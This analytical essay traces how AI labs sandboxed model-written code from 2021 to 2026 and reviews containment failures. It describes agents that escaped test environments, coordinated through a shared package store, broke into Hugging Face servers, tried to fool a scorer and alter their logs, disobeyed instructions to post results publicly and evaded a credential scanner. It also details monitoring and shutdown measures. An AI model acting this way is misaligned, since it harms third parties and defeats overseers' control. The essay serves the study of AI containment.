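Judging by browsers, a gap of a year or two between the first agents and their sandboxes would not suggest that anyone had neglected the theory. But browsers are only one case, and a hard one, because their makers had to rebuild old products that hundreds of millions of people were using and invent some of the techniques themselves. Labs were starting new products with the tools already available, so they should have been much faster.

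AWS isolated customers' code in virtual machines from the day it launched Lambda in 2014, even though containers would have been cheaper to run. A leak between customers could have ruined AWS's business, whereas a virus from a web page mostly harmed the person whose computer caught it. If this explains why AWS isolated code sooner than browser makers did, we would expect labs to have isolated code promptly when it ran on their own servers and more slowly when it ran on a customer's laptop. The first two products to compare fit this pattern. OpenAI's code-running plugin for ChatGPT, which ran code on OpenAI's servers, had a sandbox at launch, while Anthropic's Claude Code, which ran code on the customer's computer, did not.

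## How labs and evaluators isolated models from 2021 to 2026

Labs isolated model-written code from the start in every case where they have described running it on their own servers. Practice varied much more when the code ran on a customer's computer, where Anthropic at first relied on asking the user's permission. The sandbox in its coding agent was still off by default in October 2026.

### OpenAI's Codex sandbox in 2021

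OpenAI needed a sandbox in 2021 to grade its models' programming exercises. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained to write short Python programs. OpenAI graded each program by running it against tests. With 164 problems and 200 attempts at each, testing one model at one setting produced 32,800 programs, too many for anyone to read before running them. Even the largest Codex model got only 28.8% of its attempts right, so most of the programs were faulty. Codex had also learned from public code on GitHub, which is known to include malware.

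OpenAI's sandbox had to stop a program from altering the machine it ran on, remaining there after its test, reading sensitive material or sending data out. OpenAI chose gVisor, Google's container runtime with a second kernel, because a malicious program in an ordinary Docker container might take over the host. Firewall rules blocked every connection in or out except those that controlled the experiment. OpenAI also designed the sandbox to work with Kubernetes, which it already used to manage containers across many machines.

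These measures confined the programs the model wrote, but not the model itself. Chen and colleagues were worried about bugs and copied malware, and did not consider a model that might be trying to escape. In describing the sandbox, they cite a study of malware on GitHub and Google's announcement of gVisor, but no boxing papers. Yet one co-author, Dario Amodei, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which cites Babcock and colleagues. Another co-author, Beth Barnes, helped suggest WebGPT, and the WebGPT team cited Bostrom five months later when they discussed the dangers of web access. OpenAI's staff seem to have used the boxing literature to think about whether a model should have access to something, and ordinary security tools to restrict that access.

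Customers had nothing to contain yet. A separate version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggested code for programmers to run themselves.

### ChatGPT's code environment

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a Python interpreter in March 2023 and confined the code in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the code ran behind a firewall with temporary disk space and resource limits, in a session that lasted no longer than the conversation. ChatGPT's browser ran in a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems. At least six people who co-wrote the Codex paper contributed to the plugins, as did Jacob Hilton, who had defended WebGPT the year before. OpenAI therefore had people with experience sandboxing model-written code before it sold a product that needed sandboxing.

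The best account of what happened next comes from an outsider, Simon Willison, a programmer who tests AI products and writes about them. He reported in *pip install GPT* (2024) that the interpreter still could not open outside connections in July 2024, although a developer had brought in software packages through another ChatGPT feature. Mowshowitz had predicted something similar when plugins launched, that users would get around a restriction on one tool by using another.

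Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that by January 2026 ChatGPT's code environment could run shell commands and programs in ten more languages, even on a free account. Code in the container still could not open its own internet connections, but OpenAI had added two exceptions. Package installers could fetch packages through an internal OpenAI server, and a separate tool could download a file from the web, but only from an address that had already come up in the conversation.

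That condition matters because a web address can carry information. If a model could write its own addresses, an attacker could trick it into putting private data in one and sending the data to the attacker's server. Willison tried to get data out this way and failed, though he wondered whether the rule would survive attacks by an experienced security researcher. WebGPT had a similar limit in 2021.

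He found no OpenAI documentation for any of these changes and could say only that they had happened in the past few months. Companies choose what to publish about their sandboxes, and this major loosening of the network rules became public only because a customer noticed an unfamiliar tool while looking up air quality in Los Angeles.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, on July 9, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Understanding ChatGPT Work*). A summary of Willison's tests on news.baeke.info (2026) reports that the cloud version of Work runs code with real internet access and can copy projects from GitHub, while ordinary ChatGPT had apparently lost the ability to install packages. That loss may have been a fault or a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which models under test used a package store to get online. OpenAI repeatedly adjusted its network rules rather than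 steadily adding isolation, and it gave paying customers the product with the loosest rules.

### The Inspect toolkit

Isolating a model is harder for evaluators than for a chatbot's developers, because evaluators need to see what the model can do with realistic tools and a reason to use them. An agent in a hacking test, for example, needs a network to attack but must not reach a real one. AISI published its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit for such tests in August 2025.

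Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing models, runs outside the sandbox. *Sandboxing*, a page in its documentation, explains that the model's tools run in the main testing program and only the work those tools start runs in the sandbox. An evaluator can therefore replace a weak sandbox with a strong one without rewriting the test.

According to AISI's *Sandboxes*, Inspect has two built-in environments. One is a Docker container. The other, called "local", provides no isolation and is only for people already running the whole test inside another sandbox. The toolkit also has three plugins. The first runs groups of Docker containers, the second uses Kubernetes for larger and more complex simulations, and the third uses full virtual machines for high-risk tests. A written protocol helps evaluators choose, and AISI expects a senior official and a technical lead to agree on the precautions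 for each test.

AISI said its main concern at the time was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. But it was increasingly running tests in which the agent was supposed to try to escape, and researching defences against misaligned models that attack their sandboxes. It also acknowledged that its design might one day let an agent attack Inspect from inside the sandbox. In March 2026, AISI followed the toolkit with a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

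This toolkit is closer than anything else labs and evaluators have published to the ready-made container that Babcock and colleagues requested in 2016 and 2017. AISI also helped its American counterpart and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, adopt it, so several organisations evidently had a use for it. If the container project had survived, evaluators might have had a shared toolkit years sooner. However, AISI did not mention boxing research in its announcement, and it built the toolkit from standard components.

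*SandboxEval* (2025), published four months before AISI's toolkit, offers a set of checks for whether a test environment is fit to run untrusted model-written code. It cites earlier machine-learning papers that recommended properly configured containers for this purpose. So by 2025, sandboxing model-written code was a recognised problem in machine learning as well as in computer security.

### Coding agents and the permission problem

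A coding agent on a programmer's own computer needs the programmer's real files and tools, so its makers cannot just put it in an empty container. Anthropic first had Claude Code ask the user's permission for nearly everything except reading files. Anthropic thought this was workable because programmers can read commands and judge the risk.

According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of the requests. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. The share of dangerous requests they refused would be a better measure, but Anthropic has not published it. Catching the rare harmful command is hard for a person. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a programmer sees 100 a day, the programmer would meet a harmful request about once every ten working days, after approving more than 900 others.

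A sandbox makes most of these permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries, one around files and one around the network. Commands can change files only in the project folder and can reach only approved websites, through a checking program outside the sandbox. Both boundaries are needed, because an agent with open network access could leak the programmer's passwords, and an agent that could change any file could undo its own restrictions. Claude Code can work inside these boundaries without asking, which Anthropic says cut the number of permission prompts by 84%.

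However, Anthropic left the sandbox off by default. Its documentation from October 2026 lists further gaps. The sandbox covers only shell commands that Claude runs, so Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files work outside it under separate permission rules. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Administrators can close most of these gaps if they know about them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

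Anthropic's more recent alternative, auto mode, uses a second model to decide which commands are safe enough to approve. The company estimates that this model misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and it recommends using auto mode in addition to a sandbox, not as a replacement. Auto mode is a modest example of one model monitoring another, which AI control researchers had been studying since 2023.

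OpenAI made a different choice for the command-line version of its own coding agent, also called Codex, which it released on April 16, 2025. In its early instructions, OpenAI advertised a "full-auto" mode that needed no approvals because it ran without a network and inside a restricted folder. On launch day, Willison found in the code that the sandbox used a tool built into macOS, and he saw no sandbox for other systems (*openai/codex*, 2025). OpenAI added one for Linux within two weeks. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) found that by November the agent on either system could write only to folders the user had approved and had no outgoing network access by default.

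OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that limits what Codex can do and a separate approval policy that determines when Codex must stop and ask to go further. Even inside the project folder, Codex cannot write to the subfolders that hold its own settings and the project's version history. Its web search normally uses copies of pages that OpenAI has stored, which makes it harder for a stranger to plant instructions on a live page for Codex to read.

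#### Codex on Windows

OpenAI could not offer the same protection on Windows. When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to choose between approving nearly every command and letting Codex act without restriction. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that macOS and Linux come with suitable tools but Windows does not.

He considered three existing Windows features. AppContainer is a strong sandbox for apps whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may need almost any tool. Windows Sandbox gives a program a temporary virtual desktop, but Codex has to work on the user's actual files, and the home edition of Windows lacks the feature. The third option was to mark Codex as a less trusted program and the project folder as a place where such programs may write. That would have opened the folder to every other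 less trusted program on the computer.

Wiesen's team therefore built its own sandbox. The first version restricted file changes well but controlled network access only through settings that a program could ignore. The final version runs commands under user accounts that Codex creates, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of those accounts. Setting this up requires an administrator's permission, which the team had hoped to avoid.

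Among these products, this is the clearest case of a lab that wanted a sandbox but lacked the parts to build one. More boxing research probably wouldn't have supplied those parts, because Babcock and colleagues had no reason to think about a customer's Windows laptop.

### Adoption lags

The table below gives the dates for each product, based on launch announcements, documentation and change logs. "Isolation" means a technical boundary that limits which files or machines the model's actions can affect, whether or not it also blocks internet access.

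| Product | Where actions run | First ran code or browsed | Isolation available | Isolation on by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex research model | OpenAI's servers | By July 2021 | By July 2021 | By July 2021 |
| ChatGPT browsing plugin | OpenAI's servers | March 23, 2023 | At launch | At launch |
| ChatGPT code interpreter | OpenAI's servers | March 23, 2023 | At launch | At launch |
| Claude Code | User's computer | February 24, 2025 | October 20, 2025 | Not by October 2026 |
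| Codex command line, macOS | User's computer | April 16, 2025 | At launch | At launch in full-auto mode; generally by November 2025 |
| Codex command line, Linux | User's computer | April 16, 2025 | By April 28, 2025 | By November 2025 |
| Codex, Windows | User's computer | By September 2025 | October 30, 2025 (early version) | By May 2026 |
| Codex cloud | OpenAI's servers | May 2025 | At launch | At launch |
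| Jules (Google) | Google's servers | May 2025 | At launch | At launch |
| Claude's code tool in claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | September 2025 | At launch | At launch |
| Claude Code on the web | Anthropic's servers | October 20, 2025 | At launch | At launch |
| Claude Cowork | User's computer | January 2026 | At launch | At launch |

Claude Code has the longest lag. Anthropic released it on February 24, 2025. Willison searched GitHub for code that agents had submitted and found that the earliest example from Claude Code was dated February 21. The sandbox followed almost eight months (238 days) after the release, on October 20, the date on learn-anthropic's *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), a copy of the announcement. The second lag, to isolation by default, had not ended by October 2026, more than 19 months after launch, when the documentation still described the sandbox as off by default.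 On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux subsystem.

The first lag may have been shorter than eight months, because a careful programmer could have run Claude Code in a container sooner. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container for people who want to leave the agent unattended. But few users set one up, so the default protections matter more than the optional ones.

The dates for Codex on Windows are less exact. *Agent IDE* (2025), a copy of the Codex project with its change log, records an early version of the sandbox on October 30, 2025. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the finished design on May 13, 2026. Some isolation therefore took at least a month to become available, and it could have taken eight months or more to become the default.

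All seven entries that ran on a lab's servers had isolation from the start. Of the five that ran on users' computers, only Codex on macOS and Claude Cowork did. Claude Code and Codex on Windows relied on asking the user. The split resembles the earlier one between AWS and the browser makers.

Companies sometimes isolate an agent on a customer's computer from the start, as Anthropic did with Cowork. Anthropic reasoned that office workers, unlike programmers, could not be expected to judge a shell command, so a permission prompt would not protect them. It therefore ran Cowork in a virtual machine and kept the user's passwords outside it. Anthropic had launched Claude Code with permission prompts less than a year earlier. The difference came from its view of the users, though it may also have learned from Claude Code.

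Anthropic had the means to isolate Claude Code sooner. OpenAI released a coding agent with a macOS sandbox 51 days after Claude Code's release, and it used the same Apple technology that Anthropic later adopted. Anthropic's eight-month delay was still short compared with the 12 years browsers took, though browser makers had fewer finished tools to borrow.

Isolation sometimes changed after launch. Codex cloud first ran in containers with no internet access, according to *Your Robot Dev Team*, an article about its release. On June 3, 2025, OpenAI let users turn on internet access but kept it off by default. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quotes Sam Altman warning of "complex tradeoffs" and asking people to read about the risks. According to OpenAI, Codex cloud can now go online to install what a project needs, using any passwords the user has supplied. Before the agent starts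 work, OpenAI removes the passwords and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, cuts off the network.

Anthropic also loosened its design for Cowork. In the original design, the agent's main program ran inside the virtual machine, and no part of the agent could grant an exception to the rules. Because of start-up failures, Anthropic moved the main program out and left only code execution inside. The company judged that the change reduced security only slightly.

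### Labs close to the boxing debate and far from it

If the boxing debate had influenced labs, we would expect those closest to it to have isolated their models sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic employed people who had taken part in it, and DeepMind employed János Kramár, who co-wrote the container papers. Meta and the large Chinese developers had much weaker connections to the debate.

Google DeepMind is the only one of these companies to have set out a full plan for containing a misaligned model. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), has two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to have acceptable goals. For the second, DeepMind assumes that this training has failed and treats the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working for a rival. Access controls limit what the model can reach, and AI monitors check its actions for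 harm. DeepMind considers monitoring especially important because the monitors should improve as models do. It also warns that training a model against its monitor may teach the model to hide bad behaviour rather than behave well.

The plan covers systems as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults at most mental tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. This is the middle period that Hilton had doubted in 2022. DeepMind says it drew significantly on computer security for this second line of defence, an approach often called "AI control". But the document is a research plan, and it does not report which of these measures DeepMind had applied to its own models.

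The labs closest to the boxing debate differed more in how they isolated their products than the theory would suggest, and knowing about boxing did not ensure that a company would isolate an agent promptly. OpenAI sandboxed its coding agent on macOS at launch. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and made safety central to their company, took almost eight months to offer a sandbox and has still not made it the default. Google says its agent, Jules, works in a virtual machine in Google's cloud. Willison found Jules's first code submission on May 22, 2025.

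Developers outside the AI boxing debate have also built sandboxes. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, released one called SandboxFusion with *FullStack Bench* (2024), a set of programming tests for models. SandboxFusion came out eight months before AISI's toolkit, but it was meant for running test programs efficiently, while AISI's was meant for agents that carry out long tasks.

Tencent, another Chinese company, isolates agents with gVisor while training them by reinforcement learning. According to gVisor (2026), the project's own website, Tencent chose it because it protects the host, works with the Docker and Kubernetes systems that companies already have, and, unlike microVMs, can run inside ordinary virtual machines. This last feature makes it cheaper at the scale Tencent needs, with up to millions of sandboxes. OpenAI had also cited protection of the host and the fit with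 Kubernetes in 2021. Tencent may have copied American labs, or its engineers may have had the same problem and considered the same few tools.

Meta has published much less, too little to date any lag. In 2026 it added a set of tools to its chat website along with a new model, Muse Spark, and Willison files the release among his posts on code interpreters.

A fair comparison would need launch dates and default settings for the coding agents that Meta and the Chinese companies distribute to run on users' own computers, because the American labs differed on agents of this kind. Without that information, nobody can say whether the labs closest to the boxing debate were faster on average. But ByteDance and Tencent sandboxed model-written code without any visible help from boxing theory, so the debate cannot have been necessary for that step.

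AISI's announcement, OpenAI's posts on plugins and Windows, and Anthropic's account of containment do not mention any boxing papers. Anthropic refers readers to government guidance on AI agents and an international management standard. These omissions also suggest that the engineers who wrote the documents saw their work as a branch of computer security, but the evidence is weak because engineering posts rarely review academic literature.

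### Isolation inside the labs

Most of these documents are about products, which labs have a commercial reason to describe. It is harder to find out how labs isolate models during research. That isolation matters more for the threat boxing theorists had in mind, because a lab's most capable and least tested models are unreleased.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 8, 2026) partly describes how the company isolates its own coding agents. Employees cannot turn off the sandbox, although customers can. Some routine commands can still run outside it without approval. The company's network rules allow some websites, block others and require approval for the rest. Logs record what the user asked, what Codex did and which connections the network rules blocked. If security software on an employee's computer raises an alarm, another AI system reads these logs to work out what Codex was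 trying to do and sends its analysis to the security team.

These rules are stricter than the ones OpenAI set for customers, and they combine a sandbox with the kind of monitoring that AI control researchers recommend. But they cover staff's everyday use of Codex. The models that got out of OpenAI's sandbox two months later were being tested in a separate system with its own network rules, and the May post didn't show how well OpenAI had isolated them.

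## What the containment failures of 2024 to 2026 show

OpenAI's staff had plenty of warning before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the best-documented containment failure so far. They saw a model under their control get onto the internet more than six weeks earlier, and their alarms went off twice in the final two weeks, but the tests continued. Most of the other failures that labs and evaluators have described came from flawed restrictions, configuration mistakes or decisions to give models internet access. More theory about boxing would probably have prevented few of these, though a well-tested, ready-made container might have prevented some.

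### How the Hugging Face break-in developed

OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability inside its research system. The models had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store hosted on OpenAI's network that could connect to the internet. Many tests and training runs shared one login for this store. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block hacking in its products, to measure what the models could do without them.

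In its technical report of August 26, 2026, OpenAI traces the incident to April 20, when an agent first wrote its own file to the store. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, failed to get online and left a stray file behind. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

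By May 26, agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw the escape and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's dated account places an explicit decision to let a run continue a month later. On June 26, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The responders correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

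The agents then used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, and responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' logins, blocked known weaknesses and built a new copy, which incidentally erased the messages. They also reported one flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. But the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though other responders had identified it eight days earlier.

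Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), about 47 hours after the new store came into service. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to get out on July 9, but the agent then got out through the store. From July 11 to 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, using logins that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online together with flaws in the company's software. They also copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, did some of it.

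Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been broken into. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 on July 19, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store. Agents took control of part of an OpenAI research cluster in the roughly five and a half hours before staff began stopping ExploitGym runs. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

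OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour independently. The two organisations identified about 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most could already produce the answers to their test questions without solving them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, in case it could detect the cheating. OpenAI says its version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

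### What was missing in July

OpenAI already used AI models to read other models' written reasoning, called the chain of thought, and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on its own staff's use of advanced models and on its main training runs. It did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The agents were often frank in their reasoning, and one noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the task. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the first breach at Hugging Face. The company made this estimate about its own system with hindsight, but it is plausible given how openly the agents wrote.

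Some simpler safeguards were also switched off. OpenAI's products give coding agents standing instructions to stay within bounds. In early experiments after the incident, the product version of these instructions and the software around it cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the hacking filters, because they would have spoiled the measurement. It is harder to see why a model needs permission to leave the test area to show what it can do inside it. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how much the wording contributed.

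Warnings at OpenAI did not reach people who would act on them. Staff could have stopped the tests in late May, on June 27 or after July 5. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) also concludes that the company missed several chances. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A hacking test is supposed to look like an attack, which may be why the June alarm seemed less urgent than it was. OpenAI also says this kind of model behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

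The difficulty of the tasks pushed agents towards the boundary. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them (22%). Its creators had suggested that some might be impossible. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI describes the problem as "difficult tasks without a safe exit". The agents rarely gave up, and they turned to riskier methods as they ran out of legitimate ones.

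OpenAI had seen a small version of this two years earlier. Its safety assessment of the o1 model, published in September 2024, described a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start because of a fault. The model found that a configuration mistake let it reach the system managing the exercise, and it used that system to get the answer. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless but noted that it had elements of power-seeking. OpenAI's own experience, rather than boxing theory, had therefore shown well before 2026 that a broken task can lead a model to leave its test area.

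The seven guarantees that Babcock and colleagues wanted from a container would have made a fair checklist for OpenAI's test system, where at least four of them failed. Information got in and out by an unexpected route, agents in one test affected another test, and agents ran unapproved code on the package store. Secure resetting also failed, because on July 19 agents based on a different model found and reused material that earlier agents had left in the store. Accurate logging seems to have held. Agents tried to alter the record of their own actions to fool the scorer, but OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs that its scorers or monitors relied on.

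Resetting the system also failed. The 2016 list by Babcock and colleagues covered what a test might leave behind in the hardware, but not what a model might retain from training. The research model behind most of the July attack was being trained while the first message board existed, and training had rewarded some unauthorised communication between agents. Wiping the store removed the messages but not what the model had learned, and its agents soon built another board.

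### Failures at other times and places

OpenAI had contained a similar problem more quickly in another part of the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, then in limited use by staff. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at that point. OpenAI withdrew the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it and used its method in a series of record-breaking entries.

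The same model also got around a scanner designed to catch login credentials. OpenAI stopped staff from using the model, built new tests from its failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company published this account on July 20, 2026, but it had restored access several weeks earlier, so staff probably stopped using the model before July. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI therefore seems to have had a monitor that could interrupt a misbehaving agent, but not to have used it on the hacking tests.

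Outside testers have also had containment failures. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that the security company Irregular had told models they had no internet access during a hacking exercise, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used credentials it found to operate the site. It did not need a sophisticated escape to do this. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A model Meta was developing hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had made a configuration error. The two cases may be connected, because Irregular said other labs' models had been involved in related incidents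 in the same test environment.

The UK AI Security Institute, which had published the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit a year earlier, chose to connect its agents to the internet so that they could find their own tools, as a human attacker would. In a test that began on July 25, models from two labs took 19 actions outside the permitted area, such as opening accounts with real companies. The institute had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed. It noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI, by comparison, first saw forbidden internet access in May and decided to shut down the tests almost eight weeks later.

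In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a tester on its staff had told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to get out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on some obscure but public websites without being asked. The escape is evidence that the sandbox was too weak, but because the tester had asked for it, the posts are better evidence of how such a model might behave in an ordinary test.

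OpenAI's summer repairs did not prevent another failure. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. An automatic shutdown also reportedly failed.

The table sorts these cases by cause. A flaw in a tool means that a restriction was in place but failed, and a configuration error means that someone set the restriction up incorrectly.

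| Case | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 test, 2024 | Configuration error | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed April 2026 | Flaw in a tool | – |
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | Flaw in a tool | Missing monitoring |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026 | Slow escalation | Flaws in a tool; missing monitoring; choice to allow access to a shared store |
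| Irregular, disclosed August 2026 | Configuration error | – |
| Meta's outside tester, disclosed August 2026 | Configuration error | – |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Choice to allow access | – |
| OpenAI, September 20, 2026 | Flaw in a tool (tentative) | – |

The main cause of the Hugging Face break-in is a matter of judgement. A security team could reasonably blame the previously unknown flaws in the package store that the agents exploited. But every complex program has unknown flaws, and OpenAI had seen agents exploiting the package store for weeks. The simplest way to prevent the break-in would have been to stop the tests on June 27, two weeks earlier, and investigate properly.

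Most of the detailed reports come from OpenAI, so the table can't show which lab contains its models best. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), every major lab had reported recent cyber incidents. In the British test, 17 of the 19 events came from a different lab's models, though OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of attempts by each lab's models. OpenAI may have had more failures than its rivals, or it may have looked harder for them and published more.

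OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine. It gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. But it asked them to study only July 7 to 13, which came after the late-May sighting, the June alarm and the July 5 incident. The evidence that OpenAI escalated slowly therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and The Decoder reports that it wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour.

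### OpenAI's pauses and repairs

OpenAI made its most drastic changes within a day of linking its models to the break-in. On July 20 it required every job in the affected research system to run in a microVM, and at first blocked all outgoing connections. It also cut the system off from the package store and later removed the store. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model responsible.

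In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the break-in. OpenAI's own rules called for a pause at that level. The break-in made the safeguards more urgent, but it was not the only reason for them.

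The new safeguards require a lot of resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to AI systems that investigate it using more computing. For the most serious alarms, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A month after the break-in, many research jobs still had to be moved to the more secure systems.

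Anthropic did not follow. Axios reports that the company believes its safety guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That may be true, but the Mythos Preview escape is a reason to want evidence beyond the company's assurance.

During the second pause, on September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants and each new level of ability can bring surprises. By November, OpenAI had introduced them.

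OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Labs are better off discovering these weaknesses in deliberate tests, but finding so many after three months of repairs suggests that even a well-funded team cannot quickly build a reliable box for such models.

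OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs, on November 9, according to its *Safety* news page. Nine days later, the company reported that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On July 19, staff had taken about five and a half hours from the alarm to begin stopping runs. They presumably spent much of that time working out what was happening and deciding what to do, which a faster switch does not shorten.

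### How the repairs compare with the early recommendations

Most of these repairs have some precedent in the container papers that Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote in 2016 and 2017.

| OpenAI's repair | Nearest idea in the container papers | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines around all high-risk model-written code | Layers of virtual machines and process sandboxes | Already proposed |
| Two independent layers of network restrictions | Different kinds of tools, so that one flaw does not open the whole box | Already proposed |
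| Sensors and decoys that reveal an intruder | Intrusion detection and technical tripwires | Already proposed |
| Training with no live internet access | Air gaps, which Babcock and colleagues considered too burdensome | Already proposed, without enthusiasm |
| Removing or isolating services that many tests share | A requirement that one test cannot affect another | Proposed vaguely |
| Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models | Red-team exercises | Proposed vaguely |
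| Monitoring of models' reasoning and internal activity | Semantic tripwires, which nobody could yet design | Proposed vaguely |
| A central halt within 35 seconds | Tripwires | Proposed vaguely |
| A 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm | – | New |
| Safety cases before major training runs | – | New |

The first four rows are evidence against the claim that neglect caused the delay. OpenAI's engineers did not need another paper to learn about virtual machines or layered defences, which any good guide to computer security covers. OpenAI's report describes limited privileges, isolation and strong authentication as fundamentals that still matter. The company had sandboxed model-written code carefully in 2021, and in 2026 it required microVMs across the affected system on the day it discovered its part in the break-in. The software was evidently available, and the obstacle was the disruption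 to research, which OpenAI accepted only after its models had attacked another company.

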